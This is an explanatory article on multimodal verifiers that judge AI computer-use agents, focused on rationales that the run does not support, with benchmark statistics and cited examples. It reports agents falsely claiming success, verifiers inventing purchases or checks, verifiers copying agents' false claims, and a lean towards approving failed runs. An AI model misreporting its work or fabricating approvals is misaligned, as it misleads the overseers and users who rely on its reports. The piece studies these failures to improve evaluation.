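# Ungrounded reasoning in multimodal verifiers: when a judge's reasons are not supported by the run it reviewed

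## What a multimodal verifier does and what it means for its reasons to be grounded

A multimodal verifier is an AI model that reviews the work of an AI agent. The agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that operates a website, phone or desktop computer for a user by clicking, typing and scrolling. The verifier receives the user's task and a record of the agent's run, including images of the screen. It returns a verdict, such as success or failure, and usually some written reasons. Developers use the verdicts to score agents, select runs for training and correct agents while they work.

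A verifier's written reasons sometimes describe things that never happened. For example, it may approve a shopping run because "the agent paid for the item", although no screen in the run shows a payment. Such reasons are ungrounded. They can accompany either a wrong or a right verdict, but they are much harder to notice when the verdict is right.

### Agents, trajectories and verifiers

An agent reads the current screen, chooses an action, and repeats this with the new screen that the action produces. The record of a run is called the trajectory. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an alternating series of screenshots and actions, from the opening screenshot to the final screen. A trajectory can have a handful of steps for filling in a form or hundreds for a long workflow. Many agents also write out their thinking before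 each action, and most finish with an answer to the user. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for judges of web agents, includes the agent's step-by-step reasoning in the trajectory. That reasoning needs careful handling because it is the agent's own account of the run and may be mistaken.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifier as a function that maps a trajectory and a task to a number, plus an optional output such as text. The number or label is the verdict, and the text is the rationale. Rosset and colleagues want a richer output: a process score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent worked, a yes-or-no outcome, and a report that locates the failures. Under their scheme, an agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets full process credit and still fails on outcome. It therefore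 helps to establish whether a verdict measures process or outcome before calling it wrong.

### Why use a model at all

The older way to check an agent is with a script. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real kinds of website, pairs every task with a handwritten test, which may, for example, compare one element of a page with a reference value. Such a script is an oracle, meaning that it has privileged access to the state of the environment, so it doesn't have to work out from pictures whether an order went through. Two other benchmarks with oracles supply much of the evidence on multimodal verifiers. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks in a web browser, many of which combine text with an image, such as "buy this product" with a photograph. OSWorld has 369 tasks in widely used desktop applications.

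Somebody has to write each of those scripts, and they are brittle. When Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks, the official rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful. One rule required the exact string "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave the park's name in a full sentence. Expert review avoids this problem, but it is slow and expensive. Ordinary websites that aren't part of a benchmark usually have no such script.

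*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for using a general model to judge agents' runs. The WebVoyager project used GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model, in a similar way at about the same time, but with less analysis of the judgments. Pan and colleagues built two kinds of evaluator. In one, a vision-language model read the screenshot and judged the run directly. In the other, one model described the screenshot and a text-only model judged the run from that description. Excluding a weak open-weight baseline, the evaluators agreed with WebArena's oracle or with human judges on 74.4% to 92.9% of runs, depending on the design and the benchmark. Pan and colleagues could also apply the method to iPhone tasks, which had no benchmark.

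Pan and colleagues prompted the models to reason in text before giving a verdict, then kept only the verdict. Their error analysis still offers early evidence of the problem, because the reasoning was incorrect in about 10% of the correct evaluations they inspected. They sampled only 20 correct evaluations per model, so this amounts to a couple of cases each, and "incorrect reasoning" may include bad logic as well as invented facts. The result shows that a correct verdict can come with incorrect reasoning, but it is a poor estimate of how often that happens.

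### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, and the oracle marks 40 as successes and 60 as failures. A verifier accepts 30 of the 40 successes and rejects 43 of the 60 failures. Its true positive rate (TPR), the share of successful runs it accepts, is 30/40, or 75%. Its true negative rate (TNR), the share of failed runs it rejects, is 43/60, or about 72%. The 17 failures it accepts are false positives. These figures are realistic. *VeriCUA* (2026), which proposes a verifier that inspects the application directly, gives a TPR of 75.0% and a false positive rate of 27.9% for an ordinary vision-language judge on OSWorld.

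Overall accuracy here is 73%, but accuracy depends on the mix of runs:

$$\text{accuracy} = SR \cdot TPR + (1 - SR) \cdot TNR$$

where $SR$ is the agent's success rate. A verifier that approves everything scores 40% on these 100 runs. Give it an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and it scores 90%, having caught no failures in either case. Andrade and colleagues therefore ask for both rates, and with good reason, since they found that multimodal models lean towards approving flawed work, a tendency they call agreement bias.

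All of these numbers measure agreement with reference labels, which can themselves be wrong. Andrade and colleagues checked VisualWebArena's original oracle against human labels and found a TPR of 58.2% and a TNR of 95.9%. After they repaired the scripts, these rose to 92% and 100%. Human labels are imperfect too. When Lù and colleagues had a second annotator review one agent's WebArena runs, the two annotators agreed on success 89.3% of the time. A "right" verdict here therefore means one that matches the best available reference.

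### When a claim is grounded

A claim in a rationale is grounded when the screenshots or the recorded actions support it. A reader can test this by identifying the screenshot or action that would show the claim to be true, then checking whether the run contains it.

A verifier might write, "The agent sorted the kettles by price and bought the cheapest one." This sentence contains at least three claims. The sorting claim needs a click on a sort control, or a screen on which the sort menu reads "price: low to high". The purchase claim needs an order confirmation. The claim that this kettle was the cheapest needs a screen that lets one compare the prices. The run may support each claim, contradict it (the last screen shows the kettle still in the cart), or do neither (the run contains no checkout screen). The claim is ungrounded in either of the last two cases. Without evidence of payment, a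 verifier has no basis for writing "the agent paid", even if the run never shows that payment failed.

Evidence has to support the exact claim being made. A recorded click on "Place order" is evidence that the agent clicked the button, but if the next screen reads "card declined", the click does not support the claim that the agent bought anything. Similarly, the closing message "Your order is on its way!" is good evidence only that the agent told the user so. Rosset and colleagues build this rule into their verifier by letting screenshots override the agent's claims.

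Some claims are hard to check with this procedure. No single screenshot can confirm that "the agent never looked at the reviews," so a checker must go through the whole run. For a claim like "the case is opaque enough," two people may look at the relevant screenshot and still disagree.

Most rationales contain several claims, and some of them, such as the colour of a button, may not affect the verdict. A rationale should count as ungrounded only when the verdict depends on an ungrounded claim.

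### Right verdicts with invented reasons

Either the verdict or the rationale can be wrong while the other is right, so there are four combinations. The examples below use the task "Buy the cheapest electric kettle in this shop."

| | Grounded rationale | Ungrounded rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Right verdict** | The agent sorts by price, orders the first kettle and reaches a confirmation page. Verdict: success, because the sorted list puts this kettle first and the last page confirms the order. | The agent puts the kettle in the cart and stops. Verdict: failure, because the agent ordered a toaster. There is no toaster anywhere in the run. |
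| **Wrong verdict** | The agent puts the kettle in the cart and stops. Verdict: success, because the cheapest kettle is in the cart. It is, but the user asked the agent to buy it. | The agent puts the kettle in the cart and stops. Verdict: success, because the agent completed the purchase. The run has no checkout page. |

Approvals can hide the same fault as the toaster case, and the fault matters even when the verdict is right. For example, an agent might order the first search result without sorting the list, and that result might happen to be the cheapest. The verifier approves the run and writes that the agent sorted the list by price. If the first result costs twice as much on another day, a verifier that makes up the sorting step may well approve that run too.

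Verdict accuracy cannot show whether a rationale is grounded, because its calculation does not use the rationale. The verifier's TPR is 75% whether all 30 rationales for the successes it accepted are grounded or 12 of them cite a confirmation page that never appeared. Training on verdicts alone has the same limitation. *Judging the Justification* (2026) formalizes this for a judge that produces a rationale $r$ and a verdict $v$ together. Outcome supervision rewards only the probability of the correct verdict $v^{\star}$, which leaves the distribution of rationales given $v^{\star}$ unconstrained.

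Accuracy can hide large differences in judges' reasoning. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that compare pairs of chat responses and measured their spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale does not match a reference explanation. On the HelpSteer3 preference benchmark, two judges had nearly identical accuracy, 74.7% and 74.1%, but their spurious correctness was 59.0% and 40.0%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness, 5.6%, but this is probably an underestimate because the model also wrote the reference explanations and did the matching.

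Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found a similar gap between two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini. In one case, the task was to write advertisements within 100 characters. Both models picked the response that human experts preferred, but o3 recovered three of the experts' four reasons and o3-mini recovered none. o3-mini credited the winning response for having "Under 100 Characters" in a heading, and did not check the lengths.

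Neither study measures groundedness as defined here. The heading o3-mini mentioned was in the text, so its remark was true, but it was a bad reason to prefer the response. Groundedness is a minimum requirement, and a grounded rationale can still overlook what matters. The narrower finding that applies to agents is that judges with the same accuracy can differ greatly in their reasons.

### Faithfulness, and other uses of "grounded"

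Groundedness is easy to confuse with faithfulness, an older term in research on explanations. An explanation is faithful when it reflects how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues for distinguishing faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people, and for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), on models that handle images and text, quotes a warning from the researcher Camburu that a faithful explanation need not contain a correct argument for the answer.

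A rationale can have either property without the other. Suppose a verifier misreads a blurred cart page as an order confirmation, approves the run for that reason, and writes "the last page confirms the order". Its rationale is faithful but ungrounded. Suppose instead that the agent's cheerful closing message persuades the verifier to approve, but the verifier's rationale accurately describes a real confirmation page. Every claim in that rationale is grounded, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the message that persuaded the verifier.

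Groundedness and faithfulness also need different tests. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) notes that existing faithfulness tests each compare an explanation with the model that produced it, for example by inserting a new reason into the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. A groundedness test compares the explanation with the trajectory, so anyone who has the trajectory can do it. This is useful because the evidence on faithfulness is discouraging. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models used hidden cues to answer but left those cues out of their written reasoning, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to reflect real introspection. A grounded rationale can still help someone judge whether this run succeeded, however the rationale was produced. But predicting how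 the verifier will treat the next run also requires faithfulness, which groundedness does not guarantee.

In research on computer interfaces, "grounding" usually means connecting an instruction to the right element on the screen. Pan and colleagues use the word this way when they describe an agent whose actions are grounded in the page's underlying structure, such as a click on a button with a particular ID. An agent can ground every click in this sense while its verifier gives a made-up account of the result. In Self-Grounded Verification, a method from Andrade and colleagues, "grounded" has yet another meaning, which is that the model judges a run against its own prior description of how such a task should go.

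### What the verifier was able to see

Some verifiers never receive the screenshots. In the two-model design of Pan and colleagues, the model that gives the verdict reads only a caption, so the caption's omissions and fabrications carry over into its judgment. They hid the user's task from the captioning model because, when given the task, it tended to describe page features that would have suited the task but were not on the screen. NNetNav, another judge that Lù and colleagues tested, works from written summaries of how each page changed, which a language model derives from accessibility trees (text outlines of the elements on a page). According to Rosset and colleagues, the WebVoyager evaluator sees screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the action history, so anything it writes about clicks is inferred from the screenshots.

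An auditor needs the verifier's actual input as well as the full trajectory, because a claim can match the trajectory even if the verifier had no evidence for it. For example, a judge that has read only a text outline might write that "the kettle in the photo is blue". If the kettle is blue, the claim will pass a comparison with the trajectory, but the judge could not have known the colour unless the outline mentioned it.

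It is hard to tell from the verdict scores that such evidence is missing. Lù and colleagues ran one judge, built on the small model GPT-4o mini, with and without the final state of the page. Its precision, the share of runs it called successful that really were, was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% with neither the screenshot nor the accessibility tree. A stronger model might make more use of the image.

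## How ungrounded reasons look in web trajectories

The kettle shop in the earlier examples is imaginary, but Lù et al. and Andrade et al. print rationales from real verifiers with similar faults. A verifier may invent an event, copy a false claim from the agent, misread an image, or fail to mention a step that the agent skipped. The first three faults lead to ungrounded claims. A rationale that leaves out a skipped step may contain only true statements, in which case it is incomplete rather than ungrounded.

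### Where the examples come from

For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues ran agents based on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL) on 351 tasks. The tasks came from WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench (which uses live websites), and WorkArena and its harder successor WorkArena++ (which use ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows). Six web-agent researchers reviewed the screenshots, actions and agents' reasoning in the resulting 1,302 trajectories. For each run, they recorded whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

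None of the 12 judges in the study reached 70% precision over all the runs. The best, GPT-4o with a text outline of the final page, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of its approvals went to runs that the experts had marked as failures. NNetNav was lowest at 52.5%. Precision varied a lot by benchmark. The caption-based design of Pan and colleagues, rebuilt with GPT-4o, made no false approvals on WorkArena, which has only 18 basic tasks, but no judge got above 64.8% on VisualWebArena.

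Like accuracy, precision shifts with the agent's success rate, here $s$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TPR \cdot s}{TPR \cdot s + (1 - TNR)(1 - s)}$$

The verifier in the earlier worked example has a precision of 64%. If the agent succeeded nine times in ten, the same verifier's precision would be 96%.

These scores measure only verdicts, because the experts did not label the judges' reasons. AgentRewardBench examines reasons in a separate error analysis of a GPT-4o judge, which describes four common types of failure with an example of each but gives no counts. Andrade and colleagues also chose their examples as illustrations. The verifiers in both papers are models from 2025 or earlier. The examples are good evidence that these faults occur, but they can't show how common the faults are in current models.

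The verifiers did not all receive the same inputs. The judges that Lù and colleagues designed received the goal, the address of each page, every action with the agent's reasoning for it, and the final page as a screenshot or a text outline, but not the earlier screens. According to the published system prompt, the judge receives "the first and last screenshots", but the template for the message that follows has a place only for the last one.

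Andrade and colleagues gave their standard verifier every screenshot and the actions in between, but none of the agent's reasoning. If the agent gave the user an answer, the verifier received it as part of the final "stop" action. They also tested a version of Pan and colleagues' verifier, called the "rubric verifier" below, which received written criteria for judging web tasks, the list of actions and the last screenshot.

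AgentRewardBench, by Lù and colleagues, is easy to confuse with Agent-RewardBench, by Men and colleagues (2025), a different benchmark on reward models for perception, planning and safety in multimodal agents. Andrade and colleagues credit AgentRewardBench to Men and colleagues and give the hyphenated benchmark's title in their reference list. We can tell they used AgentRewardBench because the precision (85.2%) and TPR they report for VisualWebArena's original scripts exactly match those that Lù and colleagues report.

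### Invented events

The most extreme example from Andrade and colleagues involves a page of listings. The user asks for the most specific location given for the item whose picture includes a Black Friday logo. The agent's only action is to stop and answer "Shaw (Washington, D.C.)", without opening any listing.

The verifier wrote that two listings had the logo, and that clicking on either "would lead to the product page where the location information would be available". In the next sentence it credited the agent with "the most specific location given on the product page", but the agent never clicked on either listing, and the run contains no product page. The verifier had the whole record, which was one screenshot and one action. It marked the run a success and told the agent "Great job!" without saying which of the two listings the agent had identified.

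The location happens to match the benchmark oracle's answer, so the oracle passes the run too. The judge's verdict is right by that reference, and only its reasons are ungrounded. Andrade and colleagues still call the judgment incorrect because nothing in the run supports the answer. Their view is reasonable, since nobody reading the run could tell whether the agent found the answer or guessed it.

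Even a short run can contain supporting evidence. Andrade and colleagues also describe a task that asks how many hours are on the engine of the most recently listed red boat. The agent clicked on the "Boats" category and answered from the first result, without searching. The engine hours were already visible, so a verifier could point to a screen that shows them. It would need separate evidence that the boat was the most recent listing.

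A judge can also invent an event with a single word in an otherwise accurate rationale. In one of the runs from Lù and colleagues, the user asks the agent to "buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box" from the cereals category. The agent adds a box of Cocoa Puffs to the cart and stops. Its message to the user begins "I've found the cheapest cereal". The judge wrote that the agent "successfully identified and purchased" the cereal, though the agent never placed the order.

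The judge stated that a purchase had taken place, but the action list ends at the cart, with no checkout and no order. In the part of its message that the paper quotes, the agent claims only to have found the product. Lù and colleagues do not say whether this judge had a screenshot or a text outline of the final page, but every GPT-4o judge in their study received the actions. They file the case under missed instruction details, which is a fair description of the agent's mistake but does not cover the judge's unsupported claim.

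In a third case, the agent did make a purchase, but the verifier credited it with checks it never made. The task was to buy the least expensive canvas print with grapes from the "Posters & Prints" category. The agent searched for "canvas print with grapes", clicked on the first result and completed the order. The oracle passed the run, and so did the standard verifier of Andrade and colleagues, which gave a rationale of seven numbered points. Some are accurate, such as the point that the agent placed the order and reached the confirmation page. But the last point reads "At every step, the assistant verified the requirements", and the agent had done nothing to make sure that this print was the cheapest. The verifier had the search results and the click on the first of them, which should have been enough to show that the agent hadn't checked.

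Someone who spot-checks this rationale could easily find the order confirmation and trust the rest. The price claim is the one to check, because success on the task depends on it.

### Claims copied from the agent

Some false claims start with the agent. In one run from Lù and colleagues, the user wants the product page for the item in the second row and second column of a listing. The Qwen2.5-VL agent opens the second item in the first row, an energy drink, but writes in its reasoning that this is the item the user wants. The judge accepts this and writes that the agent "successfully reached the correct product page".

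A screenshot of the listing page before the click would have shown where the energy drink was in the grid. Lù and colleagues present the case as the kind of error that a judge makes without screenshots. But their screenshot judge would probably have done no better here, because it received only the final screen. That would be the drink's own page, which doesn't show its position in the grid. With or without that screenshot, the judge had only the agent's description of the layout to go on, and it could have written that it was unable to confirm the position.

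The second example is a multi-step task from WorkArena++ in which the user asked the agent to apply a search filter that included a unique ID. The agent's several attempts all failed, but it then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge approved the run, writing that the agent had "applied the filter to extract entries." The screen after the last attempt would have shown an unfiltered list. The paper does not specify which form of the final page the judge received, or whether that page still showed the list. However, the judge did have the agent's actions, which included the repeated attempts.

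In both cases the judge's sentence closely follows one that the agent wrote. A reader who suspects copying can ignore what the agent wrote about its own work and check whether anything else in the run supports the claim. The claim about the filter has no other support in the run.

Withholding the agent's reasoning removes much of this material, but not all of it. In another shopping run from Andrade and colleagues, the user wants to buy the least expensive red blanket. The agent searches for "red blanket", opens the first result, adds it to the cart and tells the user, "The least expensive red blanket has been added to the cart." The standard verifier wrote that the agent had "identified the least expensive red blanket available", which is ungrounded because the agent never compared any prices. The verifier did not receive the agent's reasoning, but the final action contains the message to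 the user. The rationale does not show whether the verifier took the claim from that message or generated it independently.

### Missing steps passed over

The deodorant run from Andrade and colleagues looks much like the cereal run. The user asks the agent to buy the cheapest deodorant in a given category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searches for "deodorant killer", adds the first result to the cart and stops without comparing prices or checking out.

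The standard verifier wrote that the agent had "successfully added the cheapest deodorant" with the right word on its packaging to the cart, and had "completed all necessary steps". The agent did add a deodorant to the cart, so that claim is grounded. The claim that it was the cheapest is ungrounded, because the run contains no sorting by price and no comparison. The verifier made no specific false claim about the purchase. The cereal judge wrote that the agent had bought the product, whereas this verifier correctly reported that the product was in the cart. It then approved the run as if the user had asked for nothing more, even though its input included the full run, which showed that the agent stopped at the cart.

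The rubric verifier also approved the deodorant run, which is more surprising because its criteria for questions that ask for information include the warning "If the ordering action is missing, the task is likely to fail." The example in the criteria is an agent that lists a shop's most-searched items without sorting them. The same reasoning applies to finding the cheapest product, but the verifier did not apply it. The verifier also quoted the product's long title, which doesn't contain the word "killer", so any support for that requirement would have to come from a picture of the packaging.

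A verifier's reasons for rejecting a run can also be incomplete. The two-step verifier of Andrade and colleagues first listed the usual steps for such a task, ending with checkout. It then marked the run a partial success, which counts as a failure in their scoring. Its reasons were that the agent had neither confirmed the word on the packaging nor sorted by price. Both reasons are sound, but the verifier didn't mention that the agent never checked out.

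The rubric verifier approved the red blanket run even though it called the agent's closing message "misleading, because the agent did not explicitly compare the prices of different red blankets". It justified the approval by saying that the agent had added a red blanket to the cart and that the user wanted the least expensive one. These statements are all true, so the rationale is grounded, but they do not show that the agent chose the least expensive blanket. The action list was enough for the verifier to spot the problem, so missing evidence does not explain the approval.

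In the travel-time case from Lù and colleagues, a user asks for the minimum driving time from the Animal Rescue League of Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The Qwen2.5-VL agent finds the route and the time appears on the screen, but the agent reports that the task is unfeasible instead of answering. The GPT-4o judge had the final screenshot and correctly reasoned that it showed the travel time. It also had the agent's last action, which was enough to show that the run had failed, because the user never got the answer. The judge did not object to that action, wrote that "all actions were confined to the task of finding the travel time", and approved the run.

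The judge may have written that sentence to answer a different question. It had to address success, side effects, efficiency and repetition in a single response, and the sentence would fit the question about side effects well. If so, the sentence is accurate, and the rationale is flawed because it omits the failure to answer the user.

### Misread images

A verifier can also look at the right screenshot and misread it. Andrade and colleagues give two examples, both from their improved two-step verifier. In one, a fairly simple VisualWebArena task requires counting the objects in an image. The agent miscounts, and the verifier, which has the image, also miscounts and passes the run. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash in this experiment, which may be why neither caught the error.

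In the other, more involved example, the agent has to count the red keys in an image and post a comment. The verifier noticed that the agent stopped before submitting the comment, but missed that it had miscounted the keys and put the comment in the wrong place. Andrade and colleagues point out that catching the misplaced comment requires knowing which small button the agent clicked. The record includes this information, since the screenshots have a numbered box around each clickable element and each click gives the number of its target. To use it, the verifier would have had to match the number in the action to a small label in the screenshot.

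The Black Friday rationale may also contain a misreading. The verifier counted two items with the logo, but the task refers to one, and the figure in the paper marks a single target.

Claims based on a misread image are harder to audit than claims about a purchase that never happened. An auditor can see from the action list alone that the agent never checked out, but has to look at the image to check a claim about five red keys.

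### Whether the verifier had the evidence

The table sets out which evidence decides each case and whether the verifier had received it.

| Run | Evidence that settles it | Did the verifier have it? | Fault in the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Friday item | The answer is the only action | Yes | Ungrounded |
| Cereal | The actions end at the cart | Yes | Ungrounded |
| Canvas print | The agent clicks the first result without comparing prices | Yes | Ungrounded |
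| Item in the wrong row | The listing page before the click | No | Ungrounded |
| Search filter | The unfiltered list after the last attempt | It had the attempts, but perhaps not the screen | Ungrounded |
| Deodorant, standard verifier | No price comparison, and the run ends at the cart | Yes | Ungrounded on price, incomplete on checkout |
| Red blanket, rubric verifier | The actions include no price comparison | Yes, and it noticed | Incomplete |
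| Travel time | The last action reports the task as unfeasible | Yes | Incomplete |
| Miscounted objects | The image itself | Yes | Ungrounded |

Ungrounded and incomplete rationales need different checks. Comparing each claim with the run will expose the claimed cereal purchase, because no screen or action supports it. This comparison won't show that the rubric verifier was wrong to approve the blanket, because the run supports the verifier's reasons. To catch that error, a checker has to list the task's requirements and see whether the rationale accounts for each one.

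Sentences like "completed all necessary steps" fall between the two. The deodorant run contradicts this one, since the user asked for a purchase and the agent did not make it. But the sentence describes no specific event, so a checker has no particular screenshot to look for. A checker can test the claim once someone lists the necessary steps.

In seven of the nine cases, the verifier approved the run even though the deciding evidence was already in its input. A fuller record of the run would not have been enough in those cases, because the verifier either failed to use the evidence or, in the blanket case, used it and still approved the run. In the other two cases, earlier screenshots would have helped with the wrong row, and the right screenshot might have helped with the filter.

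## Why verifiers give reasons the evidence does not support

Missing screenshots can explain some ungrounded claims, but not the invented cereal purchase or the other cases where the verifier had the deciding evidence. Researchers have offered three main explanations: verifiers are biased towards approval, their input is misleading or incomplete, and they misread images. All three can be true at once, but far more measurements support the bias towards approval than either of the others.

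### The lean towards approval

Andrade and colleagues measured agreement bias on about 1,300 trajectories. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the VisualWebArena runs and succeeded in 47% of them. UI-TARS-1.5, a model specialised in operating graphical interfaces, produced the OSWorld runs and succeeded in 22%. The verifiers chose between success, partial success and failure, and the scoring counted partial success as failure. The paper claims coverage of more than 13 model families, although its main results list 14 configurations from only four developers. Four of them show the range:

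| Verifier | Accuracy | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55% | 96% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 94% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 81% | 86% | 78% |

"Thinking" means the model generates a long reasoning trace before it answers. The weakest verifier approved about two thirds of the failed runs, and GPT-5, the strongest, approved 22% of them. The weakest also had the highest true positive rate (TPR), but a verifier can easily get a high TPR by approving nearly every run.

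Andrade and colleagues also report a single figure for bias, the average difference between the verifier's score (1 or 0) and the oracle's. A false approval adds 1 and a false rejection subtracts 1, so

$$\text{bias} = (1 - SR)(1 - TNR) - SR(1 - TPR)$$

This bias depends on how often the agent fails. On OSWorld, GPT-5 has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 86%, which gives a bias of 0.78 × 0.14 − 0.22 × 0.10, or about +0.09. Its two error rates are close, and much of the bias exists only because failures outnumber successes by more than three to one. On VisualWebArena, where failures and successes are about equally common, GPT-5 wrongly approves 29% of failures and wrongly rejects 17% of successes. It does lean toward approval there, though much less than the weaker models do.

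Verifiers lean further towards approval when the agent is strong. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of the failures of an agent built on the same model, but 63% of the failures of agents built on the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a similar drop as a verifier, from 42% on the GPT-4o agent to 28% on the Gemini 2.5 agent, and verifiers from OpenAI and Alibaba also over-approved the Gemini agent's runs. A simpler explanation than a model favouring its own work is that a strong agent's failures look more like successes. The agent finds a suitable product and gets it into the cart, and the verifier has to notice the one thing that is missing.

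Andrade and colleagues then tried 28 scoring templates, including numerical scales, reworded labels and criteria in shuffled order. The scores bunched at the top of the scale under nearly all of them, and the models rarely chose "uncertain" when the template offered it. The only change that mattered was a plain choice between success and failure, which lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's TNR on VisualWebArena from 47% to 36%, probably because the model could no longer label doubtful runs "partial success".

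### Remedies that change little

Andrade and colleagues tried the obvious remedies with Gemini 2.5 Flash: more reasoning, more samples and more information. Each cell below gives the TPR followed by the TNR.

| Method | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with no reasoning first | 91 / 44 | 97 / 60 |
| Chain of thought (the standard verifier) | 90 / 47 | 97 / 63 |
| Chain of thought, majority of eight samples | 92 / 48 | 97 / 62 |
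| Chain of thought, with web search | 92 / 44 | not reported |
| Written criteria for web tasks | 83 / 53 | not reported |
| Thinking | 90 / 55 | 95 / 73 |
| Thinking, majority of eight samples | 91 / 55 | 95 / 71 |

Chain of thought, an instruction to reason step by step before answering, raises TNR by three points on each benchmark. The written criteria from Pan and colleagues raise TNR by another six points on VisualWebArena but lower TPR by seven.

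Majority voting takes several verdicts on the same run and keeps the most common one. It works when the model is usually right and its mistakes are occasional. Suppose that each verdict on a particular failed run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number $n$ of votes, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

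If each vote is independently correct with probability $p$, a majority of nine votes is correct 73% of the time when $p = 0.6$. When $p = 0.4$, it is correct only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single vote, because voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is correct.

Andrade and colleagues sampled 7,280 verdicts on the VisualWebArena runs. The verdicts were right 91% of the time on successful runs and only 48% of the time on failed ones. The 48% averages failures the model usually catches with failures it usually misses. Voting corrects occasional errors on the first group but makes errors on the second more certain, so the net gain is one point.

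Calibration is meant to correct skewed scores after the verifier has produced them. Platt calibration takes the verifier's confidence score $s$ and fits a curve, $1/(1 + e^{-(as+b)})$, on runs with known outcomes. Fitted on 605 labelled runs, it raised the TNR from 37% to 40%. The gain was small because 74% of the runs had scores in the top tenth of the scale. The curve gives equal scores equal outputs, so it moved those runs together to between 0.5 and 0.6, with successes and failures still mixed.

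Calibration worked much better when Andrade and colleagues replaced the stated confidence with the share of eight samples that approved the run. The TNR rose from 41% to 68%, while the TPR fell from 92% to 77%. A run with six approvals out of eight is more suspicious than one with eight, but a majority vote treats them the same. However, this version needs eight verdicts per run and hundreds of reliable labels from the same kind of task, and the people who want a verifier are usually those who lack such labels. The threshold also matters, since the TNR was only 57% with a cut-off of 0.5.

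A lack of general knowledge probably does not explain the unsupported reasons. Web search, which let the verifier look up how such tasks work, made no useful difference on its own. Combined with thinking, it raised the TNR from 55% to 61% but lowered the TPR from 90% to 73%. The same models can also describe the right procedure when asked before they see the run, which is the basis of Self-Grounded Verification.

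Of the remedies in the table, only thinking catches clearly more failures while adding almost no false rejections. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking still approved 45% of the failed VisualWebArena runs. The gain also varies by model: thinking raised the TNR of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, by only two points over both benchmarks.

### From false approvals to invented reasons

Andrade and colleagues suggest that verifiers write reasoning to rationalise flawed runs and their own wrong judgments. The first row of the table above offers some indirect support. The verifier approved 56% of the failed VisualWebArena runs without an instruction to reason first, and 53% when it wrote its reasons before the verdict. Written reasoning therefore can't be what causes the tendency to approve. The model seems disposed to approve either way, with reasons that fit the approval.

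This does not prove that verifiers rationalise. A model that misreads a page would approve the run whether or not it wrote reasons, and the direct evidence is a handful of printed examples. Settling the question would take faithfulness tests, which check whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its verdict.

The measurements also do not show how often rationales are ungrounded, because Andrade and colleagues scored only the verdicts. Some false approvals may rest on true but incomplete reasons, as in the red blanket run, and some correct verdicts may come with invented claims. Ungrounded rationales could therefore be more or less common than false approvals.

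### What the verifier receives

The agent's own words are a plausible cause, since the judges tested by Lù and colleagues sometimes repeated the agent's false claims almost word for word. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers agents that work through text and software calls, without images. Judges gave lower failure scores to runs with confident wording than to runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3.

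Removing the agent's words does not solve the problem, though. Andrade and colleagues withheld the agent's reasoning, but not its final answer to the user, and still found agreement bias in every model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* also covers AppWorld, a benchmark on which agents write no closing message and signal completion through a database entry. The judges still failed to spot false successes. The paper attributes this to judges treating a long, complex series of calls as a sign of completion, even when none of the calls changed anything.

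The agent's reasoning can help a judge a little. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 Android runs with human labels. When a GPT-5-mini judge had only three screenshots per run, adding the agent's reasoning raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.8%. The same change left a judge built on Qwen2.5-VL at 83.8%. An agent's account is often true, and it can fill in steps that the judge did not see. Relying on it becomes a problem when the judge cannot check it independently or does not do so.

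Lù and colleagues tested four versions of their GPT-4o mini judge, varying what it received about the final page. All four also received the list of actions and the agent's reasoning. "Repetition caught" is the share of runs with pointless repeated actions that the judge flagged.

| Final page given as | Precision | TPR | Repetition caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and text outline | 62.1% | 81.7% | 16.8% |
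| Text outline only | 61.5% | 86.1% | 46.4% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% | 18.5% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 59.1% |

Precision hardly changes. The judge did slightly worse with both forms of the page than with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues take this as a sign that extra information distracts, but a gap of 2.4 points in one small model is weak evidence for that.

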